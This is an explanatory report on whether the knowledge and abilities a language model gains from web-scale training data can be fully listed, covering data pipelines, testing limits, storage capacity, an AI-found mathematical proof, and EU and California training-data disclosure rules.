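# Whether anyone can list what a language model has learned from web-scale training data

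## From the web to a trained model

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. To make one, developers gather a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit that text. They don't enter facts or rules of grammar by hand. A program that predicts text well enough can also state facts, translate, write software and hold a conversation.

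Developers choose the text in bulk and read almost none of it, so they do not know in detail what a finished model can recall or do. An *inventory* would be a list of a model's knowledge and abilities, complete enough that anything missing from the list could be assumed missing from the model. Anyone can list a thousand things that a model can do, but this completeness is hard to achieve. A hospital that wants to be sure a model holds none of its patient records would need it, as would a government worried about recipes for nerve agents.

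### Gathering and cleaning the text

The pretraining corpus is the text used in the first and longest stage of training. Developers measure it in tokens, the units of text a model processes, which are usually words or parts of words. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages that goes back to 2007. Most companies disclose little about what they do with this material, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its data and code. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a count for nearly every processing step, starting from 252.6 billion web documents.

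A web page arrives as HTML, the markup that tells a browser how to display it, and a program has to extract the readable text. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the company's reasoning model, many ready-made extractors keep the prose but drop mathematics and code. Microsoft's engineers wrote special extractors for some sites, and for Wikipedia they gave up on extraction and used the raw markup, which is about three times as long. PDFs need software that turns page images into text. The Allen Institute collected 238 million PDFs, mostly academic, and kept 108 million.

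The Allen Institute's software next filtered out pages that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, or were full of symbols or repeated phrases. It then used a small classifier to predict each page's language and kept the English pages. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

Language filters work on whole pages, and their thresholds are loose. For *Dolma*, an earlier corpus from the same institute, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) kept every page that the classifier gave an English score of at least 0.5. An English blog post that quotes a Portuguese song in full can easily pass such a test. Material like this, which nobody chose to include, is *incidental data*.

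Removing duplicates shrinks the dataset again. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that about half the documents in RedPajama, a widely used public corpus, were duplicates. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, deleting exact copies cut the web documents to 12.8 billion, deleting near-copies cut them to 9.8 billion, and finally removing long passages that recurred across pages left 9.7 billion. A model is more likely to memorize a passage, and so be able to recite it later, if the passage appears many times in the training data.

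Other classifiers then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, for 480 bins in total. These labels are the closest thing to a catalogue that the pipeline produces, but they are coarse. A document labelled science and technology might explain photosynthesis or how to synthesize a poison. Elazar and colleagues observed that people who build large corpora typically publish how they made the corpus but don't document its contents.

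### Mixing

Developers next decide how much of each kind of text to use. The Allen Institute trained many tiny models on different blends, measured which blends gave the best test scores, and extrapolated from the results. Its final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens was 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, with some mathematics and encyclopedia text. About one in eighty of the original web documents contributed any text to it. Microsoft AI's mix was very different, with 55% code, 16% science and engineering, 15% general web text and 3% books and journals.

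A model may not train on every document in its corpus. Microsoft's training run went through its mathematics data 5.3 times on average, but it used only 4.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion tokens of general web text available, so at least 3.6 trillion went unused. The category names can also mislead. Microsoft counted a dataset that fitted two categories under whichever came first in its table. French engineering texts therefore went under engineering, and the 1.6% listed as multilingual understates how much foreign-language text the model processed.

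### How much text there is

Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens correspond to 2,318 billion words, or about 0.76 words per token. At that rate a corpus of 15 trillion tokens holds roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 85,000 years to read it.

Several recent corpora are at least twice that size. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, one person reading nonstop would need 190,000 years to get through them, and ten thousand people reading eight hours a day would need 57 years. The estimate is rough because code yields fewer words per token than prose and because tokenizers divide text differently. The tokenizer described in *Motif 3* (2026), for example, can merge several words into one token.

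*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports the largest exact figure among these recent disclosures, 48 trillion training tokens for its smaller model. Of these, 22 trillion were used in a stage that mixed text with images and audio. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, announced in 2026 that it could scale its training data to "the order of 100 trillion tokens", including images and other media, but it gave no figure for the model it was releasing.

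| Model | Training tokens | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | English web pages, papers, code | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | General, technical and multilingual text | *Motif 3* |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 30 trillion, plus 3.55 trillion in a later stage | Web, code, books, papers | Microsoft AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | Web, code, mathematics, long documents | *DeepSeek-V4* |
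| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 48 trillion | 26 trillion of text, 22 trillion of text, images and audio | *MiMo-V2.6* |

Training corpora have only recently become too large to read. OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, has about 7.8 billion words, and a very determined person could read it in sixty years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year. In this report, a corpus is *web-scale* once people can read only a tiny fraction of it, which happens somewhere in the hundreds of billions of tokens.

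### Predicting the next token

The model is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Microsoft's model has 962 billion weights and uses about 35 billion of them to process any one token. At the start of training, the weights are mostly random and the predictions are useless.

Training repeats one step over and over. Software feeds in a passage from the corpus, and at every position the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which has about 200,000 entries in Microsoft's case. The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the loss:

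loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the passage is "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar" and the city's name is a single token. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.01, that position contributes a loss of 4.6. If it gave a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. The software then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that would.

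A sentence about Mongolia thus shifts a very large number of weights by a minute amount, and those same weights also serve sentences about cookery and tax law. A database would have a row for Mongolia with a field for its capital. The weights have no such row, and printing them out gives hundreds of billions of numbers without labels. (Whether researchers can find readable structure in them anyway is a separate matter, and the subject of a later section.)

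The weights also contain no record of their sources. Microsoft's software adjusted them about 224,000 times during the run, and each adjustment combined the contributions of 134 million tokens, about nine months of nonstop reading for one person. Those tokens came from thousands of documents, whose contributions nobody can separate by looking at the result. Each step also starts from the weights that the previous steps produced, so a document's effect depends on what came before it. A developer can log which documents went into which step, and the Allen Institute has released reconstructions of the data its runs sampled. Such a log can establish that the model was exposed to a document, but not what difference the document made.

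### Later training

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen collections. Ettinger and colleagues describe an intermediate stage of 100 billion tokens, much of it *synthetic data*, meaning text written by other models. This data includes mathematics problems, questions with answers, and worked-out chains of reasoning from systems such as Google's Gemini. Developers disagree about using synthetic data. Microsoft AI used none in pretraining and tried to remove machine-written pages from its web data.

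Developers then train the model on example conversations that demonstrate good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, an automatic checker or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model writes these attempts during training, so nobody could have found them in a corpus beforehand.

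Models also acquire some abilities by *distillation*, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, and then trained one general model to match them. Tracing the general model's skill in mathematics means examining the base corpus, the mathematics specialist's training and the distillation into the general model.

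### Facts, languages and skills

A model learns several kinds of things in this process, including facts, languages and skills, and they pose different problems for anyone who wants to list them. A fact, such as a date of birth, is a separate item that one can write down, often along with pages that state it. Knowledge of a language comes in degrees. A model may understand simple Basque but write it badly, and its knowledge draws on all the Basque text in the training data, including stray passages in English documents. A skill is a procedure that works on new cases, such as adding two eight-digit numbers the model has never encountered. The model does not look up the answer, and no single document contains the skill.

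Test results in *DeepSeek-V4* suggest that making a model larger can improve its recall of facts much more than its skills. DeepSeek trained two models on almost the same amount of text, one with 284 billion weights and the other with 1.6 trillion. On Simple-QA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the base version of the smaller model scored 30.1 and that of the larger one 55.2. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, the scores were 86.9 and 87.5. The puzzle scores may be so close because the test is nearly too easy for both models, and on HumanEval, a programming test, the larger model led by 76.8 to 69.5, so the results do not cleanly separate facts from skills. Still, inspecting the corpus alone would not have predicted how much each model could recall.

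### Three places to take an inventory

Researchers could try to list what a model has learned in three ways. They could establish what the training corpus contains. They could estimate which training examples caused the model to produce a given output. They could also question the finished model or examine its internals, regardless of where its knowledge came from.

If a home address appears once on an obscure forum page, a search of the corpus can show that the page is there. Finding out whether the model can produce the address requires testing the model, which may well be unable to. If it does produce the address, it may have learned it from a different page, so attributing the output to the forum page requires evidence of a causal link.

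The proposals in the following sections differ mainly in which of these places they examine. Documentation, audits of samples and full-text search apply to the data, training-data attribution to the causal link between data and model, and systematic questioning and the study of internals to the model itself. One other proposal is to drop the list and establish only a *bound*, a justified claim that a model's ability in some dangerous area does not exceed a stated level.

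## The case that no complete inventory is possible

Researchers have given several reasons why nobody could compile a complete inventory of a large language model. Together they form an argument with five premises:

1. An inventory is complete only if anything missing from it is also missing from the model.
2. Whoever compiles one must work either from the training data or from the model's answers to questions.
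3. People cannot read the data, because there is too much of it (the practical version of the argument).
4. Questions reveal only what somebody thought to ask about (the epistemic version).
5. A model can work out further truths from what it has learned, without limit, so any finite list leaves some out (the principled version).

The practical and epistemic versions support each other, because an exhaustive set of questions would make reading the data unnecessary, and a full reading of the data would at least suggest what to ask. The principled version doesn't need this support. The second premise is the weakest because it ignores the possibility of reading the model's weights. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the usual reason for ignoring it, which is that nobody can simply look inside a model and find out what it learned.

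### Too much to read

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021) calls the practical problem *documentation debt*, a term programmers already used for code. Developers have this problem when they collect a dataset without documenting it and let it grow too large to document afterwards.

Filters make a complete inventory harder, because a cataloguer would need to know what they removed as well as what the crawlers collected. The makers of one large web corpus removed every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual. Bender and Gebru pointed out that this removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages from LGBTQ communities that use some of the same words. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to select good pages, and nobody measured what else it rejected.

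Bender and Gebru advised developers to budget for documentation from the start and to collect only as much text as they could document thoroughly. They did not conclude that documentation is impossible, but datasets would have to shrink enormously if people did the reading. A thousand people reading full-time could get through about 40 billion tokens in a year, which is less than 1% of the final mix for Olmo 3.

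Software can process text much faster than people can, and the Allen Institute's classifiers sorted billions of documents by topic and quality. But a classifier uses only the categories its designers chose, so it does not find things that nobody thought to look for.

### Only what someone thought to look for

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It reports that a model's average loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. A list of abilities based only on tests of the small versions would have left out three-digit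 addition.

Testing the large model itself does not solve the problem, because it accepts any text as input. Ganguli and colleagues argued that areas of competence may go unnoticed until someone happens to enter a prompt that reveals them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found prompts that made it discuss any topic. An inventory compiled from fantasy prompts would have missed nearly all the other topics.

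A test reveals only knowledge that somebody thought to ask about, which is a form of *availability bias*. Bender and Gebru raised the same problem for audits of prejudice. An auditor has to start from a list of groups, so prejudice against a group that nobody listed goes untested. Most auditors started from categories in US law such as race and gender.

Having a model write the questions is of limited help. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) needed factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and asked GPT-5 for candidates. About 82% landed in the two easiest levels, whatever difficulty Li requested. For the harder levels, Li drew on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and on publication records of computer scientists, so the test covers only what those databases cover. Another approach, which a later section examines, is knowledge materialization, or questioning a model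 recursively about its own answers. Refusals also hide knowledge, and Li estimates that they can lower a heavily safety-trained model's score by tens of percentage points on questions it could otherwise answer.

The epistemic version of the argument does not apply to subjects that have already been listed. A tester can ask a model for the capital of every country, because the countries form a short, closed list. A random sample of questions from Wikidata supports a fair estimate of how much of Wikidata the model can recall. But nobody can draw a random sample from everything a model might know, because that would require a list of everything it might know, and no such list exists.

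### Truths without end

Arithmetic is the simplest illustration of the argument that a complete inventory is impossible in principle. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which make 8.1 quadrillion ordered pairs. A model that can add any such pair can produce 8.1 quadrillion correct sums, almost none of which anyone has ever written down. An inventory could list the skill instead of the sums, since the single entry "adds eight-digit numbers" covers them all.

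An inventory entry for a skill works well when the cataloguer knows in advance which questions the skill can answer, but nobody knows this for mathematical proof. A reader cannot learn from the entry "proves theorems" which theorems a model can prove, and the only general way to find out whether it can prove a particular one is to test it on that theorem. The same is true of designing a molecule or finding a flaw in a program.

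The conclusions a model derives may also be false. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, call a model's belief explicit if the training data stated it directly, and implicit if the model assembled it from pieces. In their example, a model combines the fact that fish have gills with a remark that swallows fly as if swimming, and concludes that swallows have gills. Neither statement in the data was wrong, so a cataloguer who checked the data for errors would miss the false belief.

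"Without limit" is strictly an exaggeration, because models accept inputs of bounded length and the number of possible inputs is therefore finite. But with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵³⁰¹ different prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, and a list that long would be as useless as an infinite one. The file of weights is also finite, and it determines the model's probabilities for every possible input, but nobody can look anything up in it. An inventory has to be short enough to use and clear enough to read, and the principled version of the argument depends on both requirements.

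### Four standards of completeness

Whether a complete inventory is possible also depends on what belongs in it. *Elicitation*, in the last row below, is any means of revealing what a model has learned, such as prompting, examples or further training.

| Standard | What goes on the list | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Documents seen | Every text the model trained on | Does not establish what the model retained |
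| Facts recallable on request | Every fact the model states when somebody asks | Answers change with the wording |
| Everything derivable with effort | Every conclusion the model can reach | Has no practical end, and grows with the effort allowed |
| Abilities under the best elicitation | Every task the model can do with the best help | Nobody can tell when they have found the best help |

A developer who keeps good logs can list the documents a model has seen, but what the model recalls is hard to establish. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a reworded version of the same sentence with Hamburg. Recall can also be partial. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily compressed small models still write rare words that they can no longer define.

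Strong elicitation can make a model seem to have memorized text that it has not. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string. For example, printing "cat" a thousand times on request does not show that a model memorized that text. The more help a tester gives, the harder it is to tell how much of the output came from the model and how much from the tester.

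### What it means for a model to know something

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, and the choice of definition affects what an inventory would list. Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions to language models. Under the strictest, a model knows a statement only if the statement is true, the model is confident of it, and the model believes everything that follows logically from it and nothing that contradicts it. A pragmatic definition requires this only for relevant consequences, and only with high probability. The other three require a justification, an answer motivated by truthfulness, or simply the presence of the statement in some store of knowledge.

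Fierro and colleagues tried several definitions of knowledge on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model fails the strict definition but meets the pragmatic one. It also meets the definition that requires a justification, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. A cataloguer could not use the strict definition, because entering even one fact would mean checking an endless series of consequences.

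Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether today's language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split between no (31%) and yes (34%).

An inventory of what a model has learned does not require agreement on whether models know things. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare model does not literally know or believe anything, but accepts that it "encodes" or "stores" knowledge as an encyclopedia does. A hospital worried about patient records only needs to know whether the model stores them in this sense.

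The encyclopedia comparison leaves out conclusions that a model has never produced but would accept. People have many such beliefs. Most have believed since childhood that the Moon is heavier than a teapot, without ever thinking about it. Philosophers often call these beliefs tacit, as opposed to explicit. A list of someone's explicit beliefs might be long but finite, while a list of their tacit beliefs would have no obvious end.

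Budding uses "tacit" in a narrower sense, taken from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a network has tacit knowledge if some structure inside it causes a whole family of answers, even though nobody can read that structure like a database entry. Budding's main example is an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then said that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. If one internal change alters many answers in a sensible way, a cataloguer could list the underlying fact once and leave out its consequences. That would make the list much shorter, but somebody would first have to find the structures. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed conditions for calling an internal state a belief: it should be accurate, coherent with the model's other beliefs, uniform across subjects, and used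 in producing answers.

Researchers can also test for beliefs from the outside, by questioning the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used some of a model's answers to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

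In the same study, the models' beliefs changed as they reasoned. During a single run, a model can therefore form a belief it did not hold at the start, and a cataloguer has to decide whether to include it.

### A proof found on the third day

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which its research system had found using an Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed the conjecture in 2009. It concerns polynomials that take a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all possible strings. The announcement, PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), gives this example with four bits:

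f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time. Its influence is therefore 0.02, and so is that of x₂. This makes x₄ by far the most influential bit. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are. The conjectured minimum depends on the polynomial's degree *d* and shrinks only as a fixed power of *d* as *d* grows.

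This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer answers yes after reading its input T times is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter. So on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer usually can't use exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

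PSI ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research software. The system completed a proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The proof builds on published ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, puts the guaranteed influence at roughly 1/*d*⁶ and says he does not know how much the software contributed and how much the model did.

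Whether the model knew the proof before the run began depends on what counts as knowing. A list of the documents it had seen would not have included the proof, because nobody had published one, though it might well have included the papers the proof builds on. The model also could not recall the proof on request, since the system took until the third day to find it. An inventory of what the model could derive with effort would have included the proof if it allowed three days of work by many instances, but not if it allowed only one day. Under the best elicitation, the ability belongs to the model together with PSI's software. Aaronson is uncertain how much each contributed, so nobody outside the project can say what to list for the model alone.

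The model did not know the proof beforehand in the ordinary sense, just as a mathematician who proves a theorem on Wednesday did not know it on Monday. But nobody could have listed the proof beforehand either, and other people's failures would have been a poor guide to whether the model could find it. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large batch of results that OpenAI had released a few weeks before PSI's announcement, and he guessed that OpenAI had tried it. The distinction between knowing and finding out offers little reassurance to a government worried about nerve agents, because a recipe that a system works out in three days is as dangerous as one it recalls at once.

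### Storage is finite

The best reply to the argument is that a model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information, so it must be possible in principle to list what they store. Researchers measure this capacity in bits per parameter, or weight. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented large numbers of people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun. They then trained small models on the resulting biographies. Because the details were random, the models could not infer them and had to store them. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, so, leaving names aside, one biography contains

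log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also uses the 2-bit figure.

Morris and colleagues used random strings of tokens instead. They measured memorization by compression, because someone who has a model needs fewer bits to write down a string the model has memorized. As they enlarged the training set, the total a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, since training may not find the best weights. Two later studies, *Linger and Lose* (2026) and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), adapted the method and got lower figures.

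| Source | What the models had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.6 |
| *Linger and Lose* | Facts about invented people | 2.5–3.3 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

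A model with 8 billion parameters that stores 3.6 bits per parameter can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is one bit for every 520 tokens, or about one bit per page of text, so it cannot have kept its corpus word for word. It could still hold 605 million of the invented biographies, or 336 million at 2 bits per parameter and 168 million at 1 bit.

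Real web data would probably lower the figure further. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with every useful token, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. By simple proportion, that leaves room for about 8 million biographies. All these figures are extrapolated from much smaller models, but even the highest implies a list that would fit in an ordinary database. So for facts a model can recall on request, the reply succeeds against the claim that a complete list is impossible in principle.

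Knowing the size of that list does not help much in writing it. Suppose the corpus contained a billion biographies and the model kept 336 million. There are about 2 to the power of 920 million ways to choose which ones. If all the choices are equally likely, identifying the right one takes around 920 million yes-or-no answers, only slightly fewer than the billion needed to ask about each biography in turn.

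In practice some choices are much more likely than others, because models tend to retain common facts and lose obscure ones. Li used this pattern to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. After calibrating the 1,400 questions on 93 models of known size, Li could estimate a model's parameter count to within a factor of about three. But popularity is little help in predicting whether a model has retained the facts that most need finding, such as a private address or an obscure laboratory method. These facts also take up little space. A page of instructions takes less than 20,000 bits even without compression, and the model in the example has room for more than a million such pages.

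Limited storage does not limit what a model can derive, either, and it may even push models to derive more. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full and only then began to generalize. One explanation they mention is that a model without room for every example has to use the same information for many of them. On their largest text datasets, the models completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen, so even a word-for-word completion did not show that the model had stored the passage. A model can also reach a new conclusion without storing anything new, because running it does not normally change its weights. If that was true of PSI's run, the model stored exactly as much on the third day as on the first.

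## The case for documenting the training data

Developers who cannot list what a model has learned could still record where its training text came from, how they chose it and what they removed. Supporters of documentation argue that this record makes a company accountable, because authors, regulators and customers can check it without reading the corpus or understanding the model. Bender and Gebru called for such records when they warned about documentation debt.

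### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

Researchers proposed three standard forms for these records before chatbots became popular. Timnit Gebru and colleagues took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet that describes its characteristics and recommended uses. Their datasheet lists several dozen questions about a dataset, from why it was created to who maintains it. In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement for language datasets. It describes who produced the language and in what circumstances, so that users can judge whom a system might serve badly. In 2022, Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google introduced data cards, which are structured summaries with several levels of detail for different readers.

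The questions below are paraphrased samples, with the answers that the makers of a web crawl could give.

| Form | Question | Possible answer for a web crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why did you create the dataset? | To train a general-purpose language model |
| Datasheet | If it is a sample, does it represent the whole? | Nobody knows, because no list of the whole web exists |
| Datasheet | Did the people concerned consent? | Some site owners opted out, but nobody asked the writers or the people they wrote about |
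| Data statement | Which varieties of the language does it contain? | "English", according to a classifier |
| Data statement | Who wrote the text (age, gender, origin)? | Unknown for nearly every page |
| Data card | How did you collect and filter the data? | A full account, with dates, thresholds and code |

The makers of a crawl can describe their own procedure exactly, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, but they can say much less about the content and the people who produced it.

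### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if the model is free and open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the official form. The summary covers all stages of training and, in the Act's words, should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed".

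The developer reports the amount of training text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Motif 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both fall in the top box, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on more than twice as much text. The developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed.

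The rule for websites is stricter. A developer that runs its own crawlers must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission requires less disclosure about private data. Developers must disclose whether they bought licences from rights holders, and for what kinds of media, but not from whom. They must name other private datasets only if these are publicly known. They must also name any AI models on the market that generated synthetic data for them. They do not have to reveal the proportions of the mix or identify individual works. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that they tell rights holders on request whether they used a particular site.

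The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The AI Office will not check whether a developer trained on any specific work.

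### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they offer a generative AI system to Californians (Civil Code section 3111). The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, and again whenever a developer substantially modifies one. That includes companies that fine-tune somebody else's model, as Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) note in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*.

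The documentation must include a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also disclose any synthetic data and give their reasons for any cleaning or processing. Unlike the EU, California sets no thresholds for what a developer must name. The law contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

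xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that compulsory disclosure of trade secrets takes its property unconstitutionally. California's attorney general replied that the summaries are facts about a commercial product that help consumers choose, as MLex reported in *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

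The threat to trade secrets and the benefit to consumers both depend on how detailed a high-level summary must be, and both are small if a few general sentences are enough. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California answers that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November.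 It is considering only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI for now. The law remains in force, and the constitutional questions are still open.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, found that companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the assessment, which added new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

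European enforcement has since produced many more disclosures. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026), from Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 by the first week of enforcement. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now counts 80, including some from all six companies, and lists 46 models that still lack one.

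The group grades each summary on up to 242 points. Small and open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative get the best marks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. DeepSeek-V4 gets a D+ for both. The group also counts optional fields, so a low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law. A summary can also score well with very little information, as happened with Bria AI, which makes image generators. Its summary describes only licensed data, about which the Commission requires almost no detail.

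### Two summaries, line by line

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills seven pages of the official form. The table compares the main entries in OpenAI's summary with those in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Entry | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
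| Languages | Strong in English, with EU and other languages | A wide range, including English, Chinese, Basque and Breton |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licences from rights holders | "Other" | Yes, for text and images |
| Own crawler | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Most relevant domains | Types of site | Types of site, and endings such as .com and .org |
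| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Feedback, and chats that users allow it to use |
| Sources of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Unnamed models |
| Other sources | Material written by staff, vendors and hired professionals | Physical texts |

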